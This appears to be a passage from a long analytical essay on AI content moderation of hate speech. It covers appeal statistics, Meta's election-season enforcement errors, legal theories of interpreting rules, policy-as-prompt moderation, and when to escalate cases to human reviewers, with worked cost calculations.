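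Disputed decisions look much worse. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that lets EU users challenge decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. Among the posts it could review, the centre disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of 1,433 disputes (70%) over alleged hate speech left up, and in 35 of 77 disputes (45%) over posts removed as hate speech.

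These are not overall error rates, because people seldom dispute decisions they agree with. The report also doesn't separate AI decisions from human ones. Still, the frequent disagreement is troubling because the Centre judges posts by each platform's own policies. Users also win many ordinary appeals. Over two years, platforms and appeal bodies overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that people contested in the EU, according to European Commission figures reported by Agence Europe.

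### The No Kings and Brazil errors

Two public failures in October 2026 added to the doubts about Meta's automation. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. The account was down for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not use it for several more hours. A Meta spokesman first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and automated protections had wrongly suspended the account.

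In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's reelection campaign complained to the electoral court on October 10 that Meta was restricting its posts and favoring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Wallace reports that the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied any bias and blamed technical errors. Prosecutors answered that the errors differed between the candidates, which they thought undermined Meta's account. The difference does need explaining, but technical faults can affect two campaigns unequally, and Bolsonaro's campaign also said Meta had treated it unfairly. Lula won the runoff on October 25.

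If Meta's explanations are right, both failures began with automated mistakes rather than unclear categories. No reviewer had to decide what "No Kings" meant, and a better definition of hate speech would not have kept the account online. The cases are evidence that Meta lacked safeguards to stop such mistakes from silencing an important account at a critical time. They don't show that language models misjudge slurs, or even that a language model made these decisions.

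One of the Brazilian complaints does involve meaning, because Meta's automatic translation turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into one calling him a future president. This was a translation error, not a moderation decision, but a moderator relying on the translation would have mistaken an insult for praise.

The Oversight Board's co-chairs (2026) also said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error. They asked why the coalition was not in cross-check, a program in which people review decisions about important accounts before Meta acts. They said that Meta had enforced its fraud rules too strictly against Lula's advertising accounts, and that expert reviewers should have handled the case.

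In Brazil, Meta told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. That is a sensible precaution for a campaign lasting weeks, but it might not have helped No Kings, whose account was back in under two hours.

*Why did Meta change its moderation system before Brazil's elections?* (Gouveia, 2026) quotes an anonymous Meta worker who said the company had replaced many Brazilian moderators with AI during the election season. The claim comes from one person, and even if true, it doesn't establish that the replacement caused the restrictions on Lula's accounts.

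### Figures that would allow a judgment

The Board's co-chairs complained that Meta publishes counts of its activity, such as the number of accounts it removes, but no public measure of how well its election enforcement works. The same gap exists for hate speech. To show whether AI moderators can handle split categories, Meta would need to publish error rates for its Hateful Conduct policy alone, divided in several ways:

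- *By language*: the share of removals that were wrong and the share of violations that Meta missed, including in languages such as Turkish and Swahili that EU reports leave out.
- *By targeted group*: the same two rates for posts about each group, because a model may recognize antisemitic codes well and still misread the slang of gay users.
- *By exception*: the share of permitted posts that Meta wrongly removed, counted separately for self-reference, quotation, condemnation and other allowed uses.

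Each figure should come with the human reviewers' error rate on the same posts, the name of the model and the date of the test. Members of the targeted group should help label the sample, and Meta should publish how often they disagreed.

A random sample of about 385 posts is enough to estimate an error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, so testing one policy exception in each of the 24 official EU languages would take about 9,240 posts. Finding enough examples of a rare use would be harder than judging them, though Meta's slur lists would help with reclaimed slurs.

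Meta might reasonably worry that abusive users would use a table of the languages where its enforcement is weakest to decide where to post. It could publish the figures a few months late, after fixing the worst problems. People who post abuse in a language every day probably already know roughly what gets through.

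## What an AI moderator should do when no rule fits

Better data on error rates would show how often an AI moderator misapplies a platform's rules, but it would be less useful for a post the rule writers never imagined, because there may be no agreed correct answer. Legal philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, often using a made-up rule against vehicles in a park.

### Open texture

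In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly keeps out cars and buses, but the legislators never considered a child's electric toy car. They had decided that quiet in the park mattered more than motor traffic, but not whether it mattered more than a child's fun. The word "vehicle" doesn't settle that, so whoever applies the rule has to choose. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. He thought it unavoidable because legislators can't foresee every case and don't fully know what they want until a case comes up.

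*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) distinguishes open texture from vagueness. "Bald" is vague because we already know that some men will be borderline. A word with open texture can seem precise until something unexpected happens. Meta's ban on sexualized "photoshop" probably seemed clear enough until people could make fake nudes without editing a photograph.

Sometimes a rule's words are clear but applying them gives a bad result. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who debated Hart, imagined a railway station that bans sleeping to stop people from living there. A passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train has broken the rule, though it wasn't meant for people like him. A slur list without exceptions would also flag the tribute to Udaiya Chamar, though it wasn't meant for tributes.

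Legislators can write precise rules or broad standards. Hart thought a precise rule works when one feature of an act nearly always outweighs the rest, as with killing. When circumstances vary too much, the law uses a standard such as "reasonable care" and lets courts work out the details. A platform can likewise ban comparing people to animals, or ban degrading people for their religion. Users can more easily predict what the ban on animal comparisons covers, but it misses new kinds of insult. The broader ban covers new insults but leaves the moderator to decide what is degrading. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adds that broad standards are safer where institutions such as appeal courts can correct a misreading.

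### Turning a policy into a prompt

An AI moderator's own instructions have open texture. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes why such instructions are easier to revise than a classifier. When the guidelines change, relabelling the posts that trained a classifier is often impractical. With policy-as-prompt, staff put the guidelines, an instruction to classify and the post into a single prompt, and a language model returns a category. If staff add a sentence about a new insult, the model can apply it to the next post.

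The drawback is that the results depend entirely on the policy's text. Individual mistakes partly cancel out in a large set of labeled examples, but not in a prompt. Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini the same policies in several styles and having it moderate requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists. The model was most accurate with the version that used bullet points and sections and least accurate with the wordiest version, although the content was nearly the same. Accuracy also changed with the file format, such as plain text or JSON.

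Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had almost identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%), but they did better on different categories and gave different answers to some of the same requests. A platform that checked only overall accuracy would consider the edit harmless, even though it had changed the outcome for some users.

GPT-4o-mini is a small and fairly old model. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes tests of legal interpretation in which leading models were less sensitive to a prompt's framing than smaller ones, though they still gave some implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. The problem has probably shrunk since 2025 without disappearing.

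Adding facts and examples to the policies raised accuracy on average, much as detailed rules helped the models tested on Bluesky posts. But Palla and colleagues warn that staff may favor rules a model can process easily over rules that need context. For example, a platform could ban a list of emojis mainly because a list is easy to put in a prompt.

Some developers train models specifically for this work. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that label text under whatever policy a platform supplies, a feature it advertises as "Bring your own policy" (*gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*). OpenAI published test results in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The models judged each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model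 was correct on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was trained from and 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking.

The 46.3% score counts only the cases where the model got every policy right, so its accuracy on a single policy could be much higher. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single one.

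OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its models, which are also too slow and expensive to read everything on a platform. Its own similar system uses smaller classifiers to select content for the larger model to examine, so a new insult that they miss may never reach the larger model.

### A new insult judged four ways

Suppose a platform forbids comparing people to animals, filth or disease because of their religion. The policy's stated purpose is to let people of every faith take part without being degraded. Two weeks ago, users in one country began using the teapot emoji to mock a religious minority's headwear. A local newspaper posts a photograph of worshippers leaving a service, and someone comments "So many today", followed by three teapots.

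**Applying the words literally** would leave the comment up, because a teapot isn't an animal, filth or a disease. Schauer argues that we must sometimes accept a bad result to stop judges, officials or police officers from rewriting rules to suit their own idea of the best outcome. That argument applies well to a model that makes millions of decisions. If it reads rules literally, users can predict what it will do, and it forbids only what people have chosen to forbid. But people can evade a literal rule by inventing a new symbol. Hart objected that fixing a word's meaning in advance settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake in them.

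**Follow the rule's purpose.** The comment probably comes down, because it ridicules worshippers for their faith. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) suggests that models can reason this way. The study gave 13 models short stories about everyday rules. In one, a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb customers. A guest with a guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a guest with a squawking parrot does the reverse. The models considered both wording and purpose, as people do. Four of them did so even with stories written after their training ended.

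The teapot comment is like the parrot. Models disagreed about such cases in one experiment, where Gemini Pro 1.5 found a violation in nearly half of them and Claude 3 Opus in about a fifth. Each rule in the experiment's stories also had one simple purpose that nobody would dispute, which is rarely true of a rule on hate speech.

The main objection to purposive reading is that it lets the model make policy. "Without being degraded" could also cover a harsh joke about a religion's doctrines, which many platforms allow. A user who had read the rule would not know that the joke was forbidden. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe a related danger, which they call "normative smuggling", in which a model makes a value judgment and presents it as the neutral meaning of a word. Judges make such judgments too, but they sign their reasons and other courts can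 overrule them. A model may apply the same reading to a huge number of posts before anyone notices.

Hart's account partly answers this charge. Somebody has to make a choice in an unforeseen case, and leaving the teapots up is also a choice. The charge is therefore strongest when a model uses a rule's purpose to forbid something the wording allows, and weaker when the model spares a post the wording prohibits, such as one containing a reclaimed slur. A platform could let its model use purpose only to spare posts, but new insults would then stay up until staff changed the rule.

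Platforms should at least tell the model which method of interpretation to use. In a study by He and colleagues, five models judged whether chatbot conversations complied with rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models generally read the rules broadly, though most read a rule against toxicity and racism narrowly. On the five most disputed rules, naming a method of interpretation in the prompt usually reduced disagreement.

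Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that He and colleagues treat disagreement as a defect, when it may reflect a term that reasonable people understand differently. Both have a point. A platform needs consistency, because two users who post the same thing deserve the same result. But disagreement between models about a post is useful evidence that the policy doesn't settle it.

**The model could reason from past decisions.** Suppose the platform has previously removed monkey emojis from under a photograph of Black footballers. The teapots also liken members of a protected group to something that isn't human, so the model removes the comment. But a precedent doesn't show which of its features mattered. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to copy him. The boy can't tell whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat. In the monkey case, the decisive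 feature may have been the setting or a centuries-old racist comparison. The teapot has no such history. A model that chooses which resemblance counts is therefore making policy too, and less visibly than one that cites a purpose.

Early mistakes can also spread when later decisions copy them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that some judges guard against this by deciding only the dispute in front of them. A platform could do the same by recording a decision about teapots under photographs of this minority, rather than about household objects in general. Palla and colleagues suggest a safer way to use collections of difficult cases, which is to test a prompt on them before deploying it.

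A model could **decline to decide**, as courts sometimes do when a dispute isn't ready for a ruling. It would report that the policy doesn't settle the case, provided its designers allow that answer, which they often don't. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that state law had banned for depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case under that description, but a librarian couldn't learn that from a yes or no. Declining isn't neutral, because somebody still has to decide whether the worshippers can see the comment in the meantime. A model could also decline too often, leaving people with more posts to judge than they can handle.

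For the teapot comment, it seems best for the model to report a gap in the policy and let a person decide whether to remove it. The comment's wording and purpose support opposite decisions, and the precedent is arguable. Declining to decide is also less of a drawback than it used to be, because policy-as-prompt lets staff fill a gap quickly. If they decide that the emoji is an insult in this setting, one new sentence can settle thousands of later comments without the model having to invent an offense. Still, a better prompt can't replace the people who write it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and a sense of the community's broader values.

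### Whether to presume a violation

When a model can't classify a post, a default determines what happens to it. The Oversight Board and Meta disagreed about the default in the case of the German post about "gang rape specialists". Meta leaves such a post up when it is unclear whether the author means more than half of the group. The Board's majority wanted Meta to remove it unless the author makes the narrower meaning clear, for example by writing "some immigrants".

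The majority argued that Meta can't investigate a post the way a court investigates a crime. Meta has to act quickly on incomplete information, they said, and waiting until violence was imminent would be too late. The majority also counted the cumulative harm of many similar posts. A minority replied that this idea of harm is so elastic that it hardly requires proof that a post caused any harm.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar criticism in a commentary by a former Meta employee who had worked with the Board. Because the German post gave the address of a parliamentary page about non-German suspects in gang rapes, Cato read it as a complaint that migration policy had admitted more offenders, not as a claim about most immigrants. It predicted that presuming the worse meaning would cause a great deal of political speech to be removed wrongly. It also accused the Board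 of inconsistency for reading feminist posts more charitably.

Meta declined to change the default, explaining that posts about "some" or "lots of" people may be part of a legitimate debate. This only partly answers the Board, which would have allowed posts about "some" immigrants anyway. Sentences that give no quantity are harder to judge. A rule about 50% suits them badly, because people who talk this way seldom have a percentage in mind. For example, "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is an acceptable sentence even though most mosquitoes don't carry it.

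The better default depends on how often unclear posts turn out to be violations and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the share of unclear posts that really break the rule, H the harm of leaving one up, and F the harm of wrongly removing one. Presuming a violation does less harm when:

p × H > (1 − p) × F

If wrongly removing a post and wrongly leaving one up are equally harmful, a platform should presume a violation only when more than half of unclear posts break the rule. If wrongly leaving one up is three times as harmful, more than a quarter is enough. The Board's majority thinks leaving hateful posts up is very harmful because they accumulate, while Cato thinks removing permitted posts is very harmful because they concern politics. Neither estimates what share of unclear posts break the rule. Meta could estimate it by having people who know the language and the local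 debate read a sample of unclear posts alongside each poster's other comments.

The answer also depends on which posts a platform groups together. Like the monkey emoji, the teapot emoji is usually harmless, but most teapots posted under photographs of this minority may be insults. A default should therefore cover the teapot only under such photographs. It should also expire unless staff renew it, since "tugeges" stayed on Meta's slur list after its meaning had changed.

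### Steps short of removal

A platform can do more than leave a post up or take it down. In 2025 the Oversight Board found that two posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag broke a rule on hateful ideologies, but it left them up because removal was not the least intrusive way to address the harm (*Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*). Cato criticized much else in the Board's rulings that month but welcomed its preference for showing such posts to fewer people. In the migration cases, the majority thought labels, warning screens and reduced distribution were too weak to prevent cumulative harm, while the minority wanted Meta to consider such measures before removal.

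The best response depends largely on the kind of harm. Labels help when viewers might believe something false, as with a realistic deepfake. A label on the teapot comment would do little for the worshippers, and it would explain the insult to readers who had missed it. Reduced distribution helps when the harm grows with the audience, but the people in the photograph may still read the comments under it. Reduced distribution is also hard to challenge, because authors may never find out that the platform has limited the reach of their posts.

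There is some evidence that warnings work. Meta introduced notices telling users that a post might break the rules and giving them a chance to delete it before any penalty. Over 12 weeks in 2023, users deleted the post more than 20% of the time. But Meta gave no figure for similar users who received no notice, so users might have deleted some of these posts anyway. The figure also doesn't show how many of the deleted posts broke a rule. Some users may have deleted permitted posts because they feared a penalty, and people who reclaim slurs have particular reason to fear one.

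Warnings suit unforeseen cases because the author knows what the post means. Before publishing the teapot comment, the platform could ask whether the emoji refers to the people in the photograph. This gives an innocent author a chance to explain, though a malicious one can lie and will learn that moderators have noticed the code. A warning would also make the Board's stricter default fairer, since someone who meant "some immigrants" could add "some" before the platform removes the post.

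In the teapot case, the AI moderator could reasonably collapse the comment for now, so that readers have to click to see it. It would also tell the author and ask a person to review the comment soon. Staff can easily reverse this if the comment turns out to be about tea. The delay would matter more for a news report or a call to a protest, where hiding a post for a day can be as bad as deleting it.

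### What the model should record

Meta couldn't explain why five reviewers disagreed about the Arabic post on reclaimed slurs, because it hadn't asked them to record their reasons. An AI moderator can easily record a reason for every decision. But OpenAI warns that the written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. A long, fluent explanation may therefore mislead the person reviewing the case.

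A short record with fixed parts would be easier to check. For the teapot comment, it could contain:

- *Rule considered*: the ban on comparing people to animals, filth or disease because of their religion, with the date of the policy version.
- *Reading chosen*: literal, under which the comment breaks no rule. A purposive reading would favor removal.
- *Fact that would change the result*: a decision by policy staff that the teapot is an insult to this group.

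A reviewer can look up the rule and check that the model quoted it correctly. Recording the reading exposes the value judgment that Gur-Arieh and colleagues fear a model will hide. Staff can test the third item by changing that fact in the prompt and running the model again. If the model still leaves the comment up after they add the teapot to the policy, the recorded reason was wrong or incomplete.

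Palla and colleagues also recommend a "prompt genealogy", a history of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. Even a change in punctuation can alter decisions. With both kinds of record, staff who add the teapot to the policy could find the earlier comments that the model left up for lack of a rule, and judge them again.

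## When and how to pass a case to people

The teapot comment is a good case for a person to decide, but a platform can't escalate every doubtful post, because reviewers cost money and each case they take delays another. The platform needs a way to choose which posts to escalate and to send each one to someone able to judge it.

### When a review is worth its cost

In the 1950s the engineer C. K. Chow worked out that a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character whenever guessing would be worse on average than rejecting it. A platform can choose posts for human review in the same way.

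Let p be the chance that a post breaks the rules. Suppose that wrongly removing a post costs 5, wrongly leaving one up costs 10, and a review costs 1. Suppose also, for now, that reviewers are always right. The expected costs are:

- leaving the post up: 10p
- removing it: 5(1 − p)
- asking a reviewer: 1

A review has a lower expected loss than leaving the post up when 10p > 1, or p > 0.1, and a lower expected loss than removing it when 5(1 − p) > 1, or p < 0.8. The platform should therefore escalate posts with p between 0.1 and 0.8 and let software handle the rest. A review is most useful when p is one third, because leaving the post up and removing it then have the same expected loss.

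Real reviewers make mistakes, and later research on what computer scientists call "learning to defer" takes this into account. The model weighs its own likely error against the error of the person who would receive the case. If reviewers get 20% of posts wrong, whether or not the posts break the rules, the cost of a review becomes:

1 + 0.2 × [10p + 5(1 − p)] = 2 + p

Escalation is now worthwhile only when p is between about 0.22 and 0.5.

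| Chance of a violation | Leave up | Remove | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 4.75 | 1 | 2.05 |
| 0.15 | 1.50 | 4.25 | 1 | 2.15 |
| 0.35 | 3.50 | 3.25 | 1 | 2.35 |
| 0.65 | 6.50 | 1.75 | 1 | 2.65 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.90 |

A reviewer's error rate also varies with the type of post. Someone who is wrong 20% of the time overall may judge nudity very well but coded hate very badly, like the reviewers who left up both monkey emoji posts. Escalating a post to someone who does no better than a coin toss on that type is worse than making the better automatic decision, whatever the value of p.

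Staff cuts similarly change which posts people should review, even if the written policy stays the same. When the queue is full, each extra review displaces another, so its real cost rises. At a cost of 2, even perfect reviewers should see only posts between 0.2 and 0.6, and above about 3.3 no review is worthwhile.

### Confident mistakes

The calculation works only if p is accurate. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to a batch of posts containing a listed slur, but only 41% of them break the rules. (In Chance and Chang's audit, 41% was roughly the share of posts that most community annotators did not consider reclaimed.) If the score were right, removal would have an expected loss of 0.5 per post, and review would not be worthwhile. The actual expected loss from removal is 5 × 0.59 = 2.95 per post, compared with 1 for a perfect review and 2.41 for a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the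 time. The inaccurate score therefore leads the platform to skip review when review would reduce its losses.

Small random checks can show when a classifier's scores are wrong for a particular word. If reviewers read 50 posts that scored 0.9, they should find about 45 violations. If they find only about 20, the true share is probably between 27% and 55%, well below 90%. The platform can then correct the scores for that word so that its posts fall into the range for review. It has to check each word and language separately, because a classifier that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about one slur.

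### What experiments on human review found

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind of escalation in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and comments from about 50 news sites. The classifiers could send between 0.1% and 20% of comments to simulated reviewers who never made mistakes. One strategy sent the comments with the highest toxicity scores, and the other sent those with the highest uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5.

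Their measure of teamwork is simple:

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed comments the model had wrong

For example, if a model is right 92% of the time and sends 5% of comments to reviewers, and it would have misjudged 40% of those, the combined accuracy is 94%.

Sending uncertain comments to reviewers gave better overall results across the models and amounts of review tested. On the Wikipedia comments, switching to this strategy helped more than any improvement to the model. It also raised the share of reviews that corrected a mistake by more than 30 percentage points, though this advantage disappeared when reviewers could read a large share of the comments.

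The strategy can't find confident mistakes, however. A reclaimed slur with a score of 0.9 has an uncertainty of only 0.09, so it goes to the back of the queue. Kivlichan and colleagues warned that models could be confidently wrong about reclaimed words and about posts that answer hate speech. They tried a standard technique for handling unbalanced data, and it made the models' confidence less reliable. These were 2021 models, but the problem has persisted. The Claude system in the MultiPRIDE contest was about as confident in languages where it did badly as in those where it did well.

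*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated what human review could achieve on Twitter. Native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted within the same 24 hours in September 2022. About 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own policy, and 80% of those were still online five months later.

None of the tested models could moderate these tweets alone. Any threshold that caught most of the hateful tweets also caught many harmless ones, and GPT-5.1 had the same problem. But the classifiers ranked tweets well, and about half of the hateful ones were among the 3.2% that scored highest. Out of 100,000 tweets, reviewers would therefore read 3,200 and find about 145 hateful ones, or one in 22, compared with one in 345 without the ranking.

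The researchers then simulated reviewers who started with the tweets that combined a high hate score with the most early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. English, French and German did reasonably well, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were "effectively unmoderated". German needed about 1,000 moderators to reach a high level of protection, and Arabic needed at least ten times as many. For English, preventing 80% of exposure would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

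Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how companies spend their money, not because of technical limits. This is persuasive for ordinary hate speech, but less so for words whose meaning is disputed, since even the study's trained annotators agreed only moderately. The estimate also covers only one day of text and assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears. A company that could afford 10,000 Arabic-speaking moderators would still have to find people who know each country's slang.

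Kivlichan and colleagues favor sending reviewers the posts a model is unsure about, while Tonneau and colleagues favor sending those most likely to be hateful. The difference comes from who can remove a post. If software removes posts by itself, people are most useful where the software is unsure, but if only people can remove posts, they have to see the worst ones. Meta removes some posts automatically and leaves others to reviewers, so it needs a mixture of both kinds. Kivlichan and colleagues also suggested a mixture for platforms where a moderator must approve each removal.

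### Triggers other than the score

A platform can escalate a post regardless of the model's confidence, for example when a banned word or image appears next to a sign that an exception applies. The Oversight Board describes a case from Brazil, where Meta's software removed a picture about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved Instagram's detection of such signs. In 30 days in early 2023, the change sent reviewers 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed.

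For slurs, the signs could include first-person phrasing, quotation marks or a caption about history. They only have to make the score of 0.9 doubtful enough for a person to review the case, even if they don't prove that the exception applies.

A sudden change in how people use a word is another good reason to pass a case to people. To detect one, an AI moderator could read a random sample of posts containing each listed word every month and record whom the word describes. For "tugeges", this record might have shown a shift from Kikuyu voters to loyal voters in general. The sample must include posts that software has removed.

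A platform can easily detect disagreement by running two models on the same post, or one model with two wordings of the policy. This will catch many posts that the policy doesn't clearly settle. But agreement is weak evidence that the models are right, because they can make the same mistakes. All eight models in Patel and colleagues' study misjudged the same 260 tweets about Jews and Israel.

Reports can supply facts that no model has, especially when they come from the person shown in an image. In the case of the sexualized Instagram video, the Oversight Board found that Meta's software had flagged the post within a day as potentially harmful and likely to spread. Two users then reported it and one appealed, but none of this led to human review. Meta told the Board that a report from the woman herself would have been enough to have the video removed, but she had already closed her account.

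The Board proposed "connected accounts", which would let users name friends or relatives who can report such images for them. Meta had objected that it can't verify strangers who claim to speak for somebody else, and that false claims could lead it to remove images shared by consenting adults. Connected accounts would largely solve these problems, but only for people who set them up in advance. For everyone else, Meta could treat a friend's report as a reason to review the post rather than as proof, so that a false claim would lead to a review instead of a wrongful removal.

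The number of reports is a much worse trigger for human review, because hostile users can work together to report a harmless account. The user who wrote the Arabic post on reclaimed slurs said trolls had done this.

### Who reviews the case, and what they see

The right reviewer depends on why the case needs one. A platform could use a table like this.

| Reason for escalation | Reviewer | The post while it waits |
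|---|---|---|
| Listed slur with a possible exception | Somebody who speaks the language, knows the community's slang and may apply the exception | Stays up |
| Sexual image reported by the person shown | Specialist in such images | Hidden |
| Word whose meaning seems to have changed | Regional specialist, then the policy team | Stays up, and automatic removal of the word stops |
| Models disagree about possible hate speech | General reviewer in that language | Stays up, but the platform stops recommending it |
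| Planned suspension of a campaign or protest account | Specialist on elections | Stays up unless it threatens immediate harm |

Reviewers need permission to apply the exception as much as they need to know the language. In its 2021 response to the Board's "Two Buttons" ruling on a satirical meme, Meta said that regional and specialist teams would assess satire, but that it could not immediately extend this to ordinary moderators. It worried that doing so would slow reviews and take specialists away from more severe violations. Those are real drawbacks, but under the current restriction a satirical post can go through several reviewers without reaching one who is allowed to recognize it as satire.

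Reviewers also need to see enough context. For the Argentine protest poem, according to the Oversight Board, they needed to see all eight images, not only the one with slurs. For a comment, they need the post above it and the replies around it. The author's explanation and earlier decisions about the same word also help.

Time pressure can keep reviewers from escalating cases they are unsure about. In *Elon Musk Satire* (2024), the Oversight Board noted that it had asked Meta to give moderators access to local staff, time to consult them, and an incentive to investigate or escalate when unsure. The incentive may matter most, because if a company judges reviewers by how many cases they close, admitting uncertainty lowers their count. The company could count a justified escalation as a closed case.

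### How fast, and what happens meanwhile

Waiting makes a review less useful. If half of a post's eventual audience has seen it by the time a reviewer opens it, removal can prevent only half the harm. In the example with perfect reviewers, the lowest p that justifies a review doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

Platforms therefore have to decide which cases to review first. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the harm from a post waiting in a review queue as proportional to its views, which are hard to predict. A classic rule for queues is to start with the job that prevents the most harm per minute of work. Suppose one post gains 6,000 views an hour and takes ten minutes to judge, while another gains 2,000 and takes two minutes. Reviewers would take the second post first, because reviewing it saves 1,000 hourly views per minute of work, compared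 with 600 for the other.

Always putting quick decisions first is efficient, but a case about a reclaimed slur that requires a call to a regional expert could wait indefinitely behind easy ones. Such cases need a separate queue with its own staff and deadline.

Platforms would do better to decide in advance, based on the likely harm, what happens to content if no one reviews a case by the deadline. In the Indian deepfake case, Fortune (2024) reported that Meta automatically closed both the unreviewed report and the user's appeal, so the image stayed up. Under a default based on harm, a nude image would stay hidden if the person in it reported it and no one reviewed the report in time.

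Even a short wait for human review can be too long for a political account. After Meta suspended its Instagram account, the No Kings Coalition (2026) asked the company to guarantee that a person would review every automated moderation action related to the midterm elections within an hour. That would have helped a little, but a review before the suspension would have helped much more. The deadline would also be hard to meet for every post about an election, and could take reviewers away from threats and sexual abuse. A guarantee limited to suspensions of candidates, parties and major civic groups would be easier to keep.

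### Cross-check

Meta reviews some posts more carefully through its cross-check program, which has two parts. One covers people and organizations on a list. The other handles far more posts and uses an algorithm to pick them from any user. The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations about the program in 2022, and Meta's replies show how hard it is to escalate difficult cases well.

Meta agreed to use reviewers who speak the language and know the region "wherever possible". It warned that waiting for reviewers in another time zone could delay decisions, so some cases would go through translation tools. When Meta replied, only the reviewers for listed accounts could make certain decisions that depend on context. Meta promised to explore letting other reviewers make them too, but said that quality and consistency had suffered when it extended such decisions to larger groups. So when the algorithm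 picked an ordinary user's post for a second review, the reviewer might not have had the authority to make the decision it needed.

The list's obvious weakness is that somebody has to think to add an account before it gets into trouble. No Kings was apparently not on it. Wallace reports that a Senate candidate in Florida also faced restrictions this fall, which Meta again blamed on its systems. Meta refused to let users apply for a place, because abusers might exploit the process, but it agreed to explore nominations from civil society groups. Such nominations should help known activists more than a drag performer with 800 followers. For reclaimed slurs, the algorithmic part is more promising, if it looks for signs of an exception and not only for large audiences.

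Extra review can also harm other users, because a harmful post may stay up while it waits. Meta said it already removed the most severe material during this time and showed some other posts to fewer people. But it declined to publish how many views harmful posts collected before reviewers took them down. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the speech cross-check protects justifies the harm from the delay. When the queue for algorithmically chosen posts grew too long, Meta let the previous decision stand after a certain time, which limits the backlog but leaves some users without a second review.

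### Appeals that claim an exception

Appeals are a company's last chance to catch a confident mistake internally. They work only if someone other than the original decision-maker reviews them. According to the Oversight Board, in one case from the Israel–Gaza war, Meta removed footage of a strike at a hospital and rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier's score, without human review of either decision.

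The main proposals for improving such appeals come from the Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme*. In December 2020 an American user posted a comment with a cartoon of a figure with a Turkish flag for a face, sweating over which of two buttons to press. One button said that the Armenian genocide was a lie, and the other said that the Armenians were terrorists who deserved it. One reviewer decided the meme was hate speech, and another decided it broke a separate rule against cruelty. Meta removed the comment. The Board restored it because most members thought the meme condemned genocide denial by showing that its excuses contradict each other. A minority thought the user's intention wasn't clear enough.

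The Board recommended that Meta let users claim a policy exception when they appeal, and that it prioritize those appeals for human review. At the time, Meta ranked appeals by how recently it had removed the post, the size of the audience, and its confidence in the original decision. Presumably it reviewed the decisions it doubted first. If software had removed a post for a reclaimed slur with a confidence score of 0.9, the appeal would then wait longest, even though the user had explained why the removal was wrong.

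The Oversight Board recommended that Meta let users explain a post when they appeal, and that it give priority to appeals claiming an exception. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals*, the option to explain a post reached Facebook in August 2023 and Instagram that November. In June 2026 the Board still counted this as partly implemented, because Meta had not told it which countries and languages had the option. Five years after the recommendation, Meta was still assessing whether it could give exception claims priority.

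Meta has a practical reason to hesitate. Most people who appeal a hate speech removal explain themselves, which meant roughly 200,000 explanations a day in February 2024. If each took two minutes to read, Meta would need over 800 people reading for eight hours a day. Prioritizing appeals that include an explanation would also do little to narrow the queue, since most of them do.

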